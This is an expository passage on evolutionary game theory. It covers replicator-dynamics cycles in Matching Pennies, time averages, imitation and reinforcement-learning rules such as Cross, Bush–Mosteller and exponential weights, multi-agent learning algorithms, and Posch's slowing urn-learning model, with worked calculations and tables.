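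Near the equilibrium, the factors x(1 − x) and y(1 − y) are both nearly 1/4. If X and Y are the distances of x and y from one half, the equations become approximately dX/dt = Y/2 and dY/dt = −X/2. These describe steady circular motion with a period of 4π, or about 12.6 units of time. If each person reviews their strategy about once per unit of time and switches with a probability equal to the gain, each person makes about a dozen reviews per cycle.

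Larger cycles take longer to complete. Maynard Smith and Hofbauer express the speed with elliptic integrals, and converting their formula to these payoffs gives a period of 14.0 for the cycle through (0.8, 0.5). The period rises to 24.2 for a start at (0.99, 0.5) and 33.2 for a start at (0.999, 0.5). On wide cycles, play is near the edges of the square much of the time, where one of the strategies has few players to copy.

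### Averages over a cycle

Although the state never settles, its time average does, and the proof takes a few lines. Divide the equation for x by x(1 − x). The left-hand side is then the rate of change of ln(x/(1 − x)), the logarithm of player 1's odds of showing heads, so

d/dt ln(x/(1 − x)) = 2y − 1.

Over one cycle x returns to its starting value, and so do its log-odds. The total of 2y − 1 over the cycle is therefore zero, so y averages one half. The same step applied to the equation for y shows that x also averages one half. In the general cyclic game, ay − b(1 − y) replaces 2y − 1, and y averages b/(a + b), which is again the equilibrium value. Player 1's return to the starting point fixes player 2's average, because player 1s could not end where they began if heads had a higher total payoff than tails over the cycle.

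The average of y is already close to one half before a cycle is complete. On the cycle through (0.8, 0.5), player 1's log-odds stay between −1.39 and 1.39, so they change by at most 2.77. After T units of time, the average of y is therefore within 1.39/T of one half. After 100 units, or about seven cycles, the error is at most 0.014.

In the original form of the replicator equation, the growth rate of heads equals the payoff of heads minus the average payoff. This growth rate is the rate of change of ln x. Since ln x also returns to its starting value, the growth rate averages zero over a cycle, and the population's average payoff equals the average payoff of heads. Heads earns y, which averages one half, so player 1s earn one half on average, as they do at the equilibrium. The argument works for any cyclic game because the payoff of a pure strategy is linear in the opponents' shares. In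 the battle of the sexes, males average 2.5 and females 1.25 over every cycle, whatever its size.

The joint outcomes also have the same average frequencies as in equilibrium. Player 1's payoff in Matching Pennies is 1 − x − y + 2xy, and since the payoff, x and y all average one half, xy averages one quarter. Over many cycles, each of the four outcomes therefore occurs in a quarter of the encounters, as it would if both sides tossed fair coins throughout.

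### Do the averages rescue the equilibrium?

Maynard Smith and Hofbauer conclude from such averages that the equilibrium of the battle of the sexes keeps some biological relevance although it is unstable. Hofbauer and Sigmund put more weight on the failure to converge, and argue in their survey that equilibrium alone cannot always explain how players behave in the long run.

The Nash equilibrium correctly predicts how often each side will show heads over a year and how much each will earn, so a researcher who wants only these figures can ignore the dynamics. Unlike the path of play, these figures can be predicted without knowing the starting point.

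But players on a cycle can gain by changing strategy, which nobody can do at an equilibrium. Suppose a single player 1 knows where the populations are and always plays the better side against the current player 2s. This player wins with probability y when y is above one half and 1 − y when it is below. During the half-cycle in which y is below one half, the log-odds of the player 1 population fall from 1.39 to −1.39, so the total of 1 − 2y over that time is 2.77. The other half-cycle adds the same amount. Dividing the sum, 5.55, by the period of 14.0 gives the better side an average lead of 0.40 in winning probability, so the informed player wins 70 per cent of the time. On the cycle through (0.99, 0.5), the informed player wins 88 per cent of the time.

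The equilibrium payoff is a poor guide to what a player could have earned. Ordinary imitators earn an average of one half because their shares change too late, while an attentive outsider does much better against the same opponents. The averages also don't show how large the swings are, which matters for short-term planning, and the theory can't be used to predict their size without the starting point.

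The proof also requires the state to keep returning, or at least to stay away from the edges of the square. If the cycles widen towards the edges, the log-odds grow without bound and the average may not settle, as Hofbauer and Sigmund report for some versions of rock-paper-scissors. The two-by-two result is still exact, but the behaviour of the time average depends on the particular dynamics and game, so it is a weak general defence of Nash equilibrium.

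### Other imitation rules

The cycles stay closed if people switch at any rate that rises with the payoff difference, not only at a proportional rate. Such a rule replaces each bracket in the two equations with a function of that bracket that has the same sign. Player 1's log-odds still change at a speed that depends only on y, and player 2's at a speed that depends only on x. We can therefore separate the variables as before and get a new height, again the sum of a part in x and a part in y. Each part still peaks at the equilibrium and falls without limit towards the edges, so the contours are still closed loops.

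This is why all the power rules that Rieder studies give closed cycles. The limiting case, "imitate the better", needs extra care because the direction of motion jumps when the better strategy changes. Rieder follows a path through the four quarters around the equilibrium and shows that it returns exactly to its starting point.

In Matching Pennies, "imitate the better" makes each player's log-odds rise or fall at a constant speed of 1. Starting from (0.8, 0.5), the state passes through (0.5, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8) before returning, as it does under the replicator equation, but its path between these points runs closer to the equilibrium. For example, between (0.8, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.2) it goes through (0.67, 0.33), while the replicator path goes through (0.72, 0.28). A full cycle takes 5.5 units of time, compared with 14.0 under the replicator equation.

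Under "imitate the better", the time average of play can differ from the equilibrium. The log-odds return to their starting value if y spends equal time above and below its equilibrium value, however far away it goes, so the equilibrium is the median of y over time. In Matching Pennies, the symmetry of the game still gives an average of one half. In the game with prizes of 3 and 1, the equilibrium value of y is 0.25. If people compare average payoffs and start from (0.9, 0.25), y swings between 0.04 and 0.75 and averages about 0.31. All these rules produce closed cycles, but the exact agreement between averages and equilibrium depends on proportional imitation.

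Some imitation rules respond to more than the payoff difference. John Maynard Smith's version of the replicator equation divides the growth rates by the population's average payoff. Hofbauer notes that in constant-sum games such as Matching Pennies, the state then spirals in to the equilibrium.

### Logarithmic payoffs

Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026), in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, keep the replicator equation but change the payoffs. They use the equation to describe a single player thinking through a game before making a move, where x is what the player intends to do, y is the player's prediction of the opponent, and each keeps adjusting to the other. In the replicator equation, the logarithm of a strategy's probability grows with its payoff, much as a Bayesian reasoner adds up the logarithms of the evidence for a hypothesis. Ruiz-Serra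 and colleagues therefore score each strategy with the logarithms of the opponent's probabilities, weighted by the entries in the payoff table. In Matching Pennies, heads scores ln y instead of y, and tails scores ln(1 − y) instead of 1 − y.

The lead of heads for player 1 is then ln(y/(1 − y)), which is player 2's log-odds. Write v for player 1's log-odds and w for player 2's. The equations become dv/dt = w and dw/dt = −v, which describe motion around a circle at constant speed. Every cycle takes 2π (about 6.3) units of time, whatever its size. With expected payoffs, the lead of heads cannot exceed 1, so wider cycles take longer. With logarithmic payoffs, the lead grows in proportion to the log-odds, so speed increases in proportion to the distance around the cycle.

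| Starting point | Proportional imitation | "Imitate the better" | Logarithmic payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.5) | 12.7 | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 14.0 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| (0.99, 0.5) | 24.2 | 18.4 | 6.3 |

The table gives the period of one cycle. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose using the difference as a behavioural test. If an experimenter could start people on cycles of different sizes, they could see whether the period changes.

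Other cyclic games still have closed cycles under logarithmic payoffs, but usually around a point that is not a Nash equilibrium of the original game. In the game with prizes of 3 and 1, player 1 is indifferent when y³ = 1 − y, which gives y = 0.68 instead of the equilibrium value of 0.25. The Stag Hunt keeps its saddle, but hunting stag becomes the better choice once the other player is 43 per cent likely to do so, rather than 60 per cent.

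In games with a dominant strategy, the Bayesian version moves players away from that strategy. It multiplies payoffs by the logarithms of probabilities, which are negative, so a strategy with larger payoffs against every action of the opponent gets a *lower* score. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and defecting pays more whatever the other does. With payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector, cooperation's score exceeds defection's by −2 ln y − ln(1 − y), where y is the probability that the opponent cooperates. This difference is always positive, so every interior path ends in mutual cooperation. The same reversal leads players to mutual defection in the Harmony game, where cooperating is better for everyone. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore warn against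 treating the Bayesian version as the more rational one.

The reversal also depends on how strategies are scored. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues leave out a constant that the full likelihood includes for each strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, including it would favour defection by 1.79, but cooperation's lead is never less than 1.91, so the reversal would survive. If 20 were added to every payoff, the constant would favour defection by 1.98, and defection would lead in some states. Adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change the players' incentives, so it is hard to see why it should change their reasoning.

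Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not identify a learning rule that follows the logarithmic equation on average, and they leave open which learning algorithms, if any, would do so. Their model includes no reward sampling or experimentation.

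## Reinforcement learning and its replicator limit

In 1951 the psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller proposed a model in which a learner takes each action with some probability, and every outcome shifts those probabilities a little. A good outcome makes the action just taken more likely. In 1973 the economist John Cross adapted the model to economic choices by tying the size of the shift to the payoff. Borgers and Sarin proved in 1997 that the average motion of Cross's version follows the ordinary replicator equation, which biologists wrote down after Cross had published his model.

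### One round of Cross's rule

Suppose a player takes action k and receives a payoff u between 0 and 1. Cross's rule raises the probability of action k and lowers the probability of every other action j:

pₖ → pₖ + αu(1 − pₖ)

pⱼ → pⱼ − αupⱼ.

The step size α lies between 0 and 1, and Cross's original rule corresponds to α = 1. Action k gains a fraction αu of the probability it does not yet have, and every other action loses the same fraction of its own probability, so the probabilities still sum to 1. The limits on payoffs keep each probability between 0 and 1. The player uses only the payoff just received.

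The expected motion takes one line of algebra, which Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, set out in their survey of the field. With probability xᵢ the player takes action i, and xᵢ rises by αuᵢ(1 − xᵢ) on average. With probability xⱼ the player takes some other action j, and xᵢ falls by αuⱼxᵢ. The average change in xᵢ is therefore

αxᵢ[uᵢ(1 − xᵢ) − Σ xⱼuⱼ] = αxᵢ(uᵢ − ū),

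where the sum runs over all the other actions. This is the right-hand side of the replicator equation multiplied by α, and it is exact for every step size.

In Matching Pennies, take x = 0.6, y = 0.7 and α = 0.1. Only the winner's probabilities change, because the loser's payoff is 0.

| Outcome | Probability | Change in x | Change in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both show heads | 0.42 | +0.04 | 0 |
| Player 1 heads, player 2 tails | 0.18 | 0 | −0.07 |
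| Player 1 tails, player 2 heads | 0.28 | 0 | +0.03 |
| Both show tails | 0.12 | −0.06 | 0 |
| Average | | +0.0096 | −0.0042 |

The replicator equation gives 0.24 × 0.4 = 0.096 for x and 0.21 × (−0.2) = −0.042 for y, and multiplying by the step size gives the two averages in the table. But x never changes by 0.0096 in a single round. It stays the same 46 per cent of the time and otherwise changes by 0.04 or 0.06. The standard deviation of its change is 0.032, more than three times the average.

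If the opponent's probabilities stay the same, this average motion raises the player's expected payoff. In the example, heads earns 0.4 more than tails, so adding 0.0096 to x raises player 1's expected payoff by about 0.004. Rules that raise expected payoff in this way, whatever the game's payoffs, are called "absolutely expedient", and Grüne-Yanoff (2013), in *Models of Mechanisms*, lists Cross's rule among them. Schlag's argument for proportional imitation starts from nearly the same requirement.

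### What the theorem covers

Let one unit of time be 1/α rounds, so smaller steps mean more rounds per unit. Borgers and Sarin's theorem, as stated in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), is that if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the random path of Cross's rule converges to the replicator path over any fixed, finite span of time as α shrinks to zero.

The random part of learning shrinks with the step size because the random jumps partly cancel. With a step size of α, a unit of time contains 1/α rounds, each with a random jump proportional to α. Once the average is taken out, the jumps have no preferred direction, so their sum grows only with the square root of their number and is proportional to √α. Near the equilibrium of Matching Pennies, one cycle takes about 126 rounds at a step size of 0.1. By the end of the cycle, the random jumps have typically moved each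 probability by about 0.4, which makes the cycle unrecognisable. At a step size of 0.001, a cycle takes about 12,600 rounds and the typical error is 0.04. Bloembergen and colleagues simulated pairs of Cross learners at this smaller step size in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Matching Pennies, and the learners closely followed the replicator paths.

The order of the two limits matters because the theorem fixes the span of time before shrinking the step size. If the step size stays fixed and play continues forever, the players can settle at a state that solutions of the replicator equation never reach. Suppose the winner of each round gets 1, the loser gets 0.5, and α is 0.1. Each time both players show heads, player 1's probability of tails shrinks by 10 per cent. Player 2's shrinks by 5 per cent, because even a loss brings a positive payoff. From (0.9, 0.9), the chance that both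 players show heads in every later round is about 4.6 per cent. From any state, the chance that the players repeat the nearest corner's actions forever is above some fixed positive number, so such a run eventually begins.

Borgers and Sarin's model can end at a pure profile that is not an equilibrium. If a run settles at heads–heads, player 2 loses every round from then on, whereas the replicator path with the same payoffs cycles forever. *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (2011) compares settling at a pure profile to extinction in a biological population, where one type takes over by chance.

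Play settles for good in this way only if the loser's payoff is above 0. If the payoff from a loss is exactly 0, the loser's probabilities don't change, so the loser eventually tries the other side, wins, and plays it more often. The waits between these switches become enormous, however. Suppose player 1 keeps losing with heads and has a 1 per cent chance of showing tails. Player 1 takes about 100 rounds to try tails, and in that time player 2's probability of heads shrinks by a factor of about 38,000. When player 2 later has to switch back to heads, the wait is tens of thousands of rounds. Adding 0.5 to every payoff would turn these waits into a permanent stop, although it makes no difference to the replicator equation.

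A learner with no opponent can also get stuck on the worse action. In a simple example, one action always pays 0.8, the other always pays 0.4, and the learner is equally likely to choose either at first. With Cross's original step size of 1, there is a 22 per cent chance that the learner picks the worse action in every round. With a step size of 0.1, the chance is less than one in a million.

With small steps, the replicator equation therefore describes play well for a long time, but it does not describe where play ends. There are two exceptions. Ianni's *Learning Strict Nash Equilibrium Through Reinforcement* shows that the approximation can hold over an infinite span where the replicator path converges fast, as it does near a strict equilibrium, but Matching Pennies has no strict equilibrium. The second is urn learning, whose steps shrink as experience grows. Hopkins and Posch (2003), in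 *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning*, prove that urn learning cannot end at a pure profile that is not a Nash equilibrium.

### When a payoff can disappoint

Cross's rule has no punishments, since a low payoff reinforces an action a little and a payoff of zero has no effect. In the more general Bush–Mosteller model, the player has an aspiration level A. A payoff above A makes the player more likely to repeat the action just taken, and a payoff below A makes the player less likely to repeat it, with the change proportional to the gap.

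Take Matching Pennies with payoffs of 1 and 0 and an aspiration level between them. After a win, player 1 moves towards the side just shown by a fraction α(1 − A). After a loss, player 1 moves towards the other side by a fraction αA. Averaging over the four outcomes as before gives

dx/dt = (1 − 2A)x(1 − x)(2y − 1) + A(y − x).

When A = 0, this is the replicator equation. The last term pulls x towards y, the probability that heads wins. This is "probability matching", choosing an action as often as it is the best choice. Borgers and Sarin already report in their working paper that the replicator process remains important when their conditions fail, but that probability matching also plays a part.

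Matching does poorly against an opponent who shows heads with a fixed probability. If player 2 shows heads 70 per cent of the time and player 1's aspiration level is 0.5, only the matching term remains and x settles at 0.7. Player 1 then wins 58 per cent of rounds but would win 70 per cent by always showing heads. *Probability matching and reinforcement learning* proposes reinforcement as an explanation for why psychologists and economists repeatedly find this behaviour in people.

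*Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations* (Borgers and Sarin, 2000) lets the aspiration level drift towards the payoffs the player receives, which can help a player whose aspiration level is too high. If player 1 always aspires to a certain win, every loss is a disappointment, and x settles at about 0.60 against the same opponent. If the aspiration level instead falls to player 1's average payoff, x settles at about 0.68, and the winning rate rises from 54 to 57 per cent, still well short of 70.

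Against another learner, disappointment has a more useful effect, because it makes the cycles shrink. The equation for x above can also be written as

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2y − 1) + A(1 − 2x)L,

where L is the probability that player 1 loses. The first part is the replicator equation, which leaves the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) unchanged. The second part always pushes x towards one half, which raises the product, and the same goes for y. The product is largest at (1/2, 1/2), so the expected motion spirals in to the equilibrium from every interior state. With an aspiration level of 0.1 and a start near the equilibrium, the distance shrinks by about 70 per cent in one cycle.

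In Matching Pennies, disappointment also keeps play from settling permanently at a pure profile, since every pure profile disappoints one of the players. It can interfere with learning too. In simulations for *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017), players with moving aspirations and a very small learning rate always ended up choosing evenly among all their moves, whatever the payoffs. But each simulation lasted only 5,000 steps, too few for players to learn much at that rate.

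### A population of ideas in one mind

Borgers and Sarin interpret a mixed strategy as a population of ideas. In *Stochastic evolution in populations of ideas*, Nicole, Sollich and Galla (2016) quote their remark about decision makers that "several possible ways of behaving are present in their minds simultaneously", and that experience determines which of them predominate. Under this interpretation, a single reinforcement learner resembles a population of imitators.

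Cross's rule can be seen as a kind of imitation, although nobody compares two payoffs. Suppose a large bag holds a fixed number of balls, each marked heads or tails. The player draws a ball, plays that side, receives a payoff u, puts the ball back, and then re-marks a random share αu of all the balls to match it. The share of heads balls then changes exactly as Cross's rule requires. It would change the same way in a population where everybody observed the same person and copied them with probability αu, without considering their own payoffs. Copying that depends only on the observed person's payoff is one of the imitation rules that lead to the replicator equation.

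In a reinforcement learner, the whole bag responds to a single draw, so luck doesn't average out as it does in a large population. A bigger bag doesn't help, because the player still plays only one ball per round. The learner can therefore end up always playing one action by chance, and only smaller steps make this less likely.

Nicole and colleagues restore the comparison of payoffs. In their model, a player picks two ideas at random from their own mind and tests both against the same idea from the opponent's mind. The first idea replaces the second with a probability that increases with the first's payoff minus the second's. With many ideas and perfect memory, this also gives the replicator equation. But the player has to know what an unused idea would have earned, which a Cross learner never knows.

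The two kinds of learning also differ when there is an actual population. Suppose half the player 1s always show heads and the other half always show tails. Among imitators, the shares playing heads and tails change fastest at this even split. Cross learners would not change at all, because their probabilities are already 0 or 1, and such probabilities stay fixed (*The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games*, 2020). *Reinforcement learning in population games* (Lahkar and Seymour, 2013) finds that the replicator equation describes a population of Cross learners only in a special case.

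If a learner shows heads with probability p, then p changes at a rate proportional to p(1 − p). The population average of p(1 − p) is x(1 − x) minus the variance of p, where x is the average p. Differences between people, which drive imitation, therefore slow reinforcement learning. If everyone has the same p, the variance is zero and x follows the replicator equation. If half the people are at 0.8 and half at 0.2, x is 0.5 but changes only 64 per cent as fast as under the replicator equation.

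Grüne-Yanoff argues more generally that a shared equation is not evidence of a shared mechanism. Among animals, payoffs are offspring, so growth is naturally proportional to payoff, but among learners the proportionality comes from one particular rule out of many plausible ones. Imitation, unlike reinforcement, also requires people to compare their payoffs with other people's, which is a problem if payoffs represent preferences. The objection is right about mechanisms, but it doesn't affect the proof that cycles close or the argument about their averages, since both use only the equation. It does affect predictions about noise, about what happens when an action becomes rare, and about the effects of variety in a population.

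### Exponential weights

Mertikopoulos and Sandholm describe "reinforcement learning" as a catch-all term for learning in which information about past payoffs shapes future choices. On this broad meaning it includes a second route to the replicator equation. Let Sᵢ be the total payoff that action i would have earned up to now if the player had always used it. Under exponential weights, the player takes each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its total:

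xᵢ = exp(ηSᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ηSⱼ).

The constant η determines how strongly totals affect choices. Taking logarithms gives

ln xᵢ = ηSᵢ − ln Σⱼ exp(ηSⱼ).

Now differentiate with respect to time. Sᵢ grows at the rate uᵢ, the current payoff of action i. The derivative of the last term is Σⱼ ηuⱼexp(ηSⱼ) divided by Σⱼ exp(ηSⱼ), which is η times the average payoff ū. The left-hand side becomes the growth rate of xᵢ, so

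dxᵢ/dt = ηxᵢ(uᵢ − ū).

This is the replicator equation at η times the usual speed. With two actions, the player's log-odds of showing heads equal η times the lead of heads over tails in total payoff, so this lead rises and falls by the same amount over a closed cycle in Matching Pennies. Players who update once per round instead of continuously follow the equation only approximately. From (0.6, 0.7) with η = 0.1, x rises by 0.00956 in one round instead of 0.0096, but such small errors accumulate over many cycles.

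A player using exponential weights needs more information than one using Cross's rule. To update the total for tails after showing heads, the player must know what tails would have earned. In Matching Pennies that means seeing the opponent's coin, or at least knowing that losing with one side means the other would have won. Grüne-Yanoff calls this kind of learning "hypothetical reinforcement."

The extra information makes learning steadier. At (0.6, 0.7) a Cross learner learns nothing from the 46 per cent of rounds that end in a loss, while exponential weights learns from every round. With steps of 0.1, the average change in x is the same under both rules to a first approximation, but the standard deviation of the change is 0.032 for Cross learning and 0.022 for exponential weights. Exponential weights also keeps a player from getting stuck on a losing action. If both players kept showing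 heads, player 2's total for tails would rise by 1 every round, and player 2 would go back to tails.

A player who sees only their own payoffs can estimate the payoffs of the actions they did not take. Each time the player takes action i and receives payoff u, they credit i with u/xᵢ and the other actions with zero. Because the player takes action i with probability xᵢ, its credit averages uᵢ, the true payoff. These estimates are noisier than observed payoffs, since a single win with an action of probability 0.01 counts as 100 wins.

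### Replicator limits in multi-agent reinforcement learning

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a field of AI research, several programs learn from payoffs in a shared environment. Each program's environment changes as the others learn, so guarantees for a single learner no longer hold. Bloembergen and colleagues describe how researchers have used replicator-like equations to predict the learning paths of such programs, choose their settings and design new programs.

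For two players with two actions, the equations all contain g, the payoff advantage of the first action over the second. In Matching Pennies, g is 2y − 1 for player 1. The table covers the algorithms that Bloembergen and colleagues compare, plus exponential weights.

| Algorithm | What the learner uses | Rate of change of x | Path in Matching Pennies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross's rule | Its own payoff | x(1 − x)g | Closed cycles |
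| Exponential weights | Every action's payoff | ηx(1 − x)g | Closed cycles |
| Regret minimisation (polynomial weights) | Every action's shortfall from the best | αx(1 − x)g, divided by a factor close to 1 for small α | Looks the same as Cross's rule |
| Frequency-adjusted Q-learning | Its own payoff | Replicator term plus an exploration term | Spirals in |
| Infinitesimal gradient ascent | The slope of its expected payoff | αg | Closed cycles |
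| Win or learn fast | The slope and a reference equilibrium | g times one of two speeds | Converges |
| Weighted policy learner | The slope | αg(1 − x) if g is positive, αgx if negative | Converges |

The first three algorithms approach the replicator equation as their steps become small. Regret minimisation does so even though it works quite differently from Cross's rule. It multiplies each action's weight by 1 minus α times the action's shortfall from the best payoff, then converts the weights into probabilities.

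Q-learning estimates the value of each action and favours actions with high estimates, while exploring the others. The exploration adds a second term to the replicator equation and makes the path spiral inwards. Garrido-Merchán notes that the combined equation is exact only for frequency-adjusted Q-learning, which makes larger corrections to the estimates of rarely used actions. Plain Q-learning updates an action's estimate only when the learner takes that action, so the equation only approximates its behaviour.

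Gradient ascent does not have a replicator limit, because its dynamics lack the factor x(1 − x). In Matching Pennies its state moves at constant speed around a circle, and every circle that fits inside the square takes the same time to complete. Bloembergen and colleagues explain the missing factor by noting that a gradient learner always knows the slope of its payoff, while a Cross learner finds out about an action only by taking it and so learns slowly about actions it rarely takes. Both learners follow closed cycles in this game. Win or learn fast breaks the cycle by taking small steps when the learner is doing better than the reference equilibrium and large steps when it is doing worse.

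Fictitious play has no replicator limit either, because the player jumps to the best reply. Grüne-Yanoff reports a result by Ed Hopkins that adding noise to the choices makes the expected motion a noisy form of the replicator equation.

Recent work mostly builds on the link between reinforcement learning and replicator dynamics. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) proves the limit for Cross's rule again as a lemma and uses the rule as inspiration for a new algorithm. In *Mutation-bias learning*, Bauer, West and colleagues (2026) use evolutionary equations to analyse whether learning algorithms converge. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) extends the approach to games in which players' actions change the situation they face next. It derives equations for actor–critic learners, which update their choices either faster or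 slower than their estimates of how good each situation is.

*TacoMAS* (2026) applies the same link to teams of language models. It shifts weight among a team's agents with an exponential-weights update, whose first-order expansion is the replicator equation. The team's average payoff then rises at a rate equal to the variance of the agents' payoffs, provided the agents share one aim. In Matching Pennies, where the players' aims are opposed, each player's average payoff rises and falls around the cycle.

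*A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning* (2026) uses the replicator equation in place of the learners. The algorithm turns a game into a nearby potential game, in which incentives don't cycle. With ten strategies per player, 96.6 per cent of the modified games converged within 100,000 steps, compared with 8.6 per cent of the originals. Deriving the replicator equation from Q-learning involves treating time as continuous, replacing random payoffs with their averages and making experimentation very small. But experimentation makes Q-learners settle in Matching Pennies, so the 8.6 per cent may understate how often real Q-learners would converge in the original games.

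*An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects more broadly that the replicator equation gives insight but misses the effects of randomness and of finite numbers of agents. These effects matter whenever step sizes are not tiny. For example, Cross learners can lock in at losing profiles.

People who train such programs usually judge progress by a curve of average payoffs. Garrido-Merchán points out that this curve can be flat while the programs' strategies keep rotating, and recommends measuring exploitability instead, which is how much more a best response would earn. Like the informed player's advantage in Matching Pennies, exploitability is zero at the equilibrium and larger on wider cycles.

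## Cycling under random learning that slows down

With a fixed step size, chance keeps moving the players of Matching Pennies from one cycle to another and can leave them stuck at a profile where one of them always loses. Posch studied players whose steps shrink, reasoning that people with a lot of experience are usually less ready to change their behaviour. Chance then matters less and less, and the players can settle into a single closed cycle, though each turn takes far longer than the last.

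### The urn and its rescaling

The model grew out of an urn process that George Pólya and Florian Eggenberger described in 1923. The urn starts with one black and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another of the same colour, and repeats this forever. Pólya later proved that the share of black balls always settles at some value, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The early draws largely determine that value, because each added ball changes the share less as the urn fills.

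Posch's players choose heads or tails by drawing from urns like this one, except that they add a number of balls equal to the payoff, which need not be a whole number. After each round they also rescale their urns, keeping the proportions, so that each urn holds n balls at round n. Suppose a player at round 10 has six heads balls and four tails balls, and wins 2 with heads. The urn then holds eight heads balls and four tails balls, and rescaling to eleven balls leaves 7.33 and 3.67. The chance of heads rises from 0.6 to 0.67.

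The rule is a special case of one that the economist W. Brian Arthur proposed in *On designing economic agents that behave like human agents* (1993). Arthur wanted artificial agents whose learning matched data from psychological experiments. His urn holds Cn^ν balls at round n, where C and ν are constants that Posch sets to 1.

Let x be the share of heads balls at round n. If the player draws heads and earns u, the new share is (nx + u)/(n + u), so x rises by u(1 − x)/(n + u). If the player draws tails and earns u, x falls by ux/(n + u). Cross's rule makes the same changes with a step size of 1/(n + u). Replacing this step size with 1/n causes an error of order 1/n², which is negligible in later rounds. The expected motion is therefore that of Cross's rule with a step size of 1/n, which is the replicator equation multiplied by 1/n. The rescaling ensures that both players have the same step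 size. Posch added it only to simplify the analysis, but it turned out to affect where play ends up.

### The theorems

If a two-by-two game has a strict equilibrium, the players end up at a pure profile with probability one. Posch shows this by finding, for each such game, a quantity that always rises along the expected motion. Since the quantity cannot rise forever, play must approach a rest point. In the Stag Hunt the rest points are the four corners and the mixed equilibrium, which is a saddle. Chance pushes the hunters off the saddle, so they end there with probability zero. They reach each of the two strict equilibria with positive probability, so if two pairs of hunters start with identical urns, one pair can end up hunting stag and the other hare.

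In a cyclic game, which has no strict equilibrium, the players cycle with positive probability. Cycling here means that the total angle the state has turned around the equilibrium grows without limit, while the angle it turns in one round shrinks to zero. If the players do not cycle, the state converges to the mixed equilibrium or to the boundary of the square.

In the working paper, Posch conjectured but could not prove that players in a game with a strict equilibrium never end up at one of the wrong corners. The journal version, Posch (1997), *Cycling in a stochastic learning algorithm for normal form games*, keeps the result on cycling and proves that players in games with strict equilibria converge to the set of Nash equilibria. The proof requires a condition on the size of the payoffs, because large payoffs can trap a player.

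### Why the random path follows one cycle

The proof relies on the constant of motion, which can be pictured as the height of a hill with its peak at the equilibrium. In Matching Pennies the height is x(1 − x)y(1 − y). To a first approximation, the average move in a round follows a contour of the hill, so the expected change in height is only of order 1/n². For example, with payoffs of 2 for a win and 1 for a loss, the height at (0.8, 0.5) is 0.04 and falls by about 0.2/n² on average in round n. If it kept falling by 0.2/n² in every round from round 1,000 on, the total drop would be only about 0.0002.

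Posch takes the height and adds the most that the remaining rounds could contribute to it on average. This sum never rises on average and never falls below zero, so it converges with probability one by a standard probability theorem. The added part shrinks to zero, so the height converges too.

Next, Posch separates each round's change into its average and a random shock. The variance of the shock in round n is at most a constant divided by n², so the variances have a finite sum. In Matching Pennies with payoffs of 2 and 1, all the shocks to x after round 1,000 typically add up to about 0.025, and those after round 100,000 to about 0.0025. The average changes are of order 1/n, and the sum of 1/n over all rounds is infinite. The combined effect of the remaining shocks therefore shrinks toward zero, while the average changes keep moving the state.

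The last step is to show that the state keeps circling. Posch compares the random path with a solution of the replicator equation over a stretch of play. The two stay close because any gap at the start of the stretch grows by no more than a fixed factor and late shocks add little to it. To keep small gaps from building up over infinitely many stretches, Posch moves the solution slightly forwards or backwards in time at the end of each stretch, which brings it next to the path again. This is possible because the height has almost stopped changing, so the random path is always close to the same closed loop. The adjusted solution stays close to the path forever and keeps going round the equilibrium, so the path does too.

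Which loop the players end up on depends on chance. Every finite sequence of actions has a positive probability. Because the step sizes sum to infinity, some sequence will take the state to whichever region we choose, at an arbitrarily late round. After that, the height will probably change very little. The height can therefore settle in any band, just as the share of black balls in Pólya's urn can settle near any value.

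### How long a cycle takes

The step of size 1/n in round n advances the replicator equation by 1/n units of time. Between round N and a later round M, these steps add up to about ln(M/N) units of time. Advancing the equation by a fixed amount of time therefore multiplies the number of rounds played by about the same factor each time.

With payoffs of 2 and 1, the advantage of a win is 1 and a small cycle lasts 4π, or about 12.6, units of time. One cycle multiplies the number of rounds by e^(4π), or about 287,000. If a cycle begins at round 10, it ends around round 2.9 million. At one round per second this takes 33 days, and the next cycle takes about 26,000 years. On the cycle through (0.8, 0.5), which lasts 14.0 units, the number of rounds grows more than a millionfold. Because of this growth, when Posch plotted two sample runs, the program stopped simulating random draws after ten million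 rounds and followed the differential equation instead.

Larger payoffs speed up the cycles. If every payoff is ten times as large, the replicator equation runs ten times as fast, and the number of rounds played grows by a factor of only e^(4π/10), or about 3.5, over each small cycle. But each payoff also moves the urn ten times as far, so the shocks are ten times larger.

| Payoff for a win and a loss | Factor by which one small cycle multiplies the rounds | Typical size of all shocks to x after round 1,000 |
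|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 287,000 | 0.025 |
| 10 and 5 | 12 | 0.125 |
| 20 and 10 | 3.5 | 0.25 |

With payoffs of 20 and 10, a cycle that starts at round 1,000 ends by about round 3,500, but it is almost impossible to see amid the random variation. The cycles become regular only after about 100,000 rounds.

There is little evidence that people slow down in this way. When Arthur fitted the rule to data from a two-choice experiment of the early 1950s, the best value of ν was 0, according to Duffy's survey *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments*. With ν = 0 the urn never grows, so the steps don't shrink. However, Duffy also notes that learning curves in experimental psychology tend to be steep at first and then flatten out. Posch calls the urn a "zero hypothesis", the simplest rule one could start from, and reports Arthur's finding that people exploit what they have learned much faster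 than the urn rule predicts.

### Why the time average need not converge

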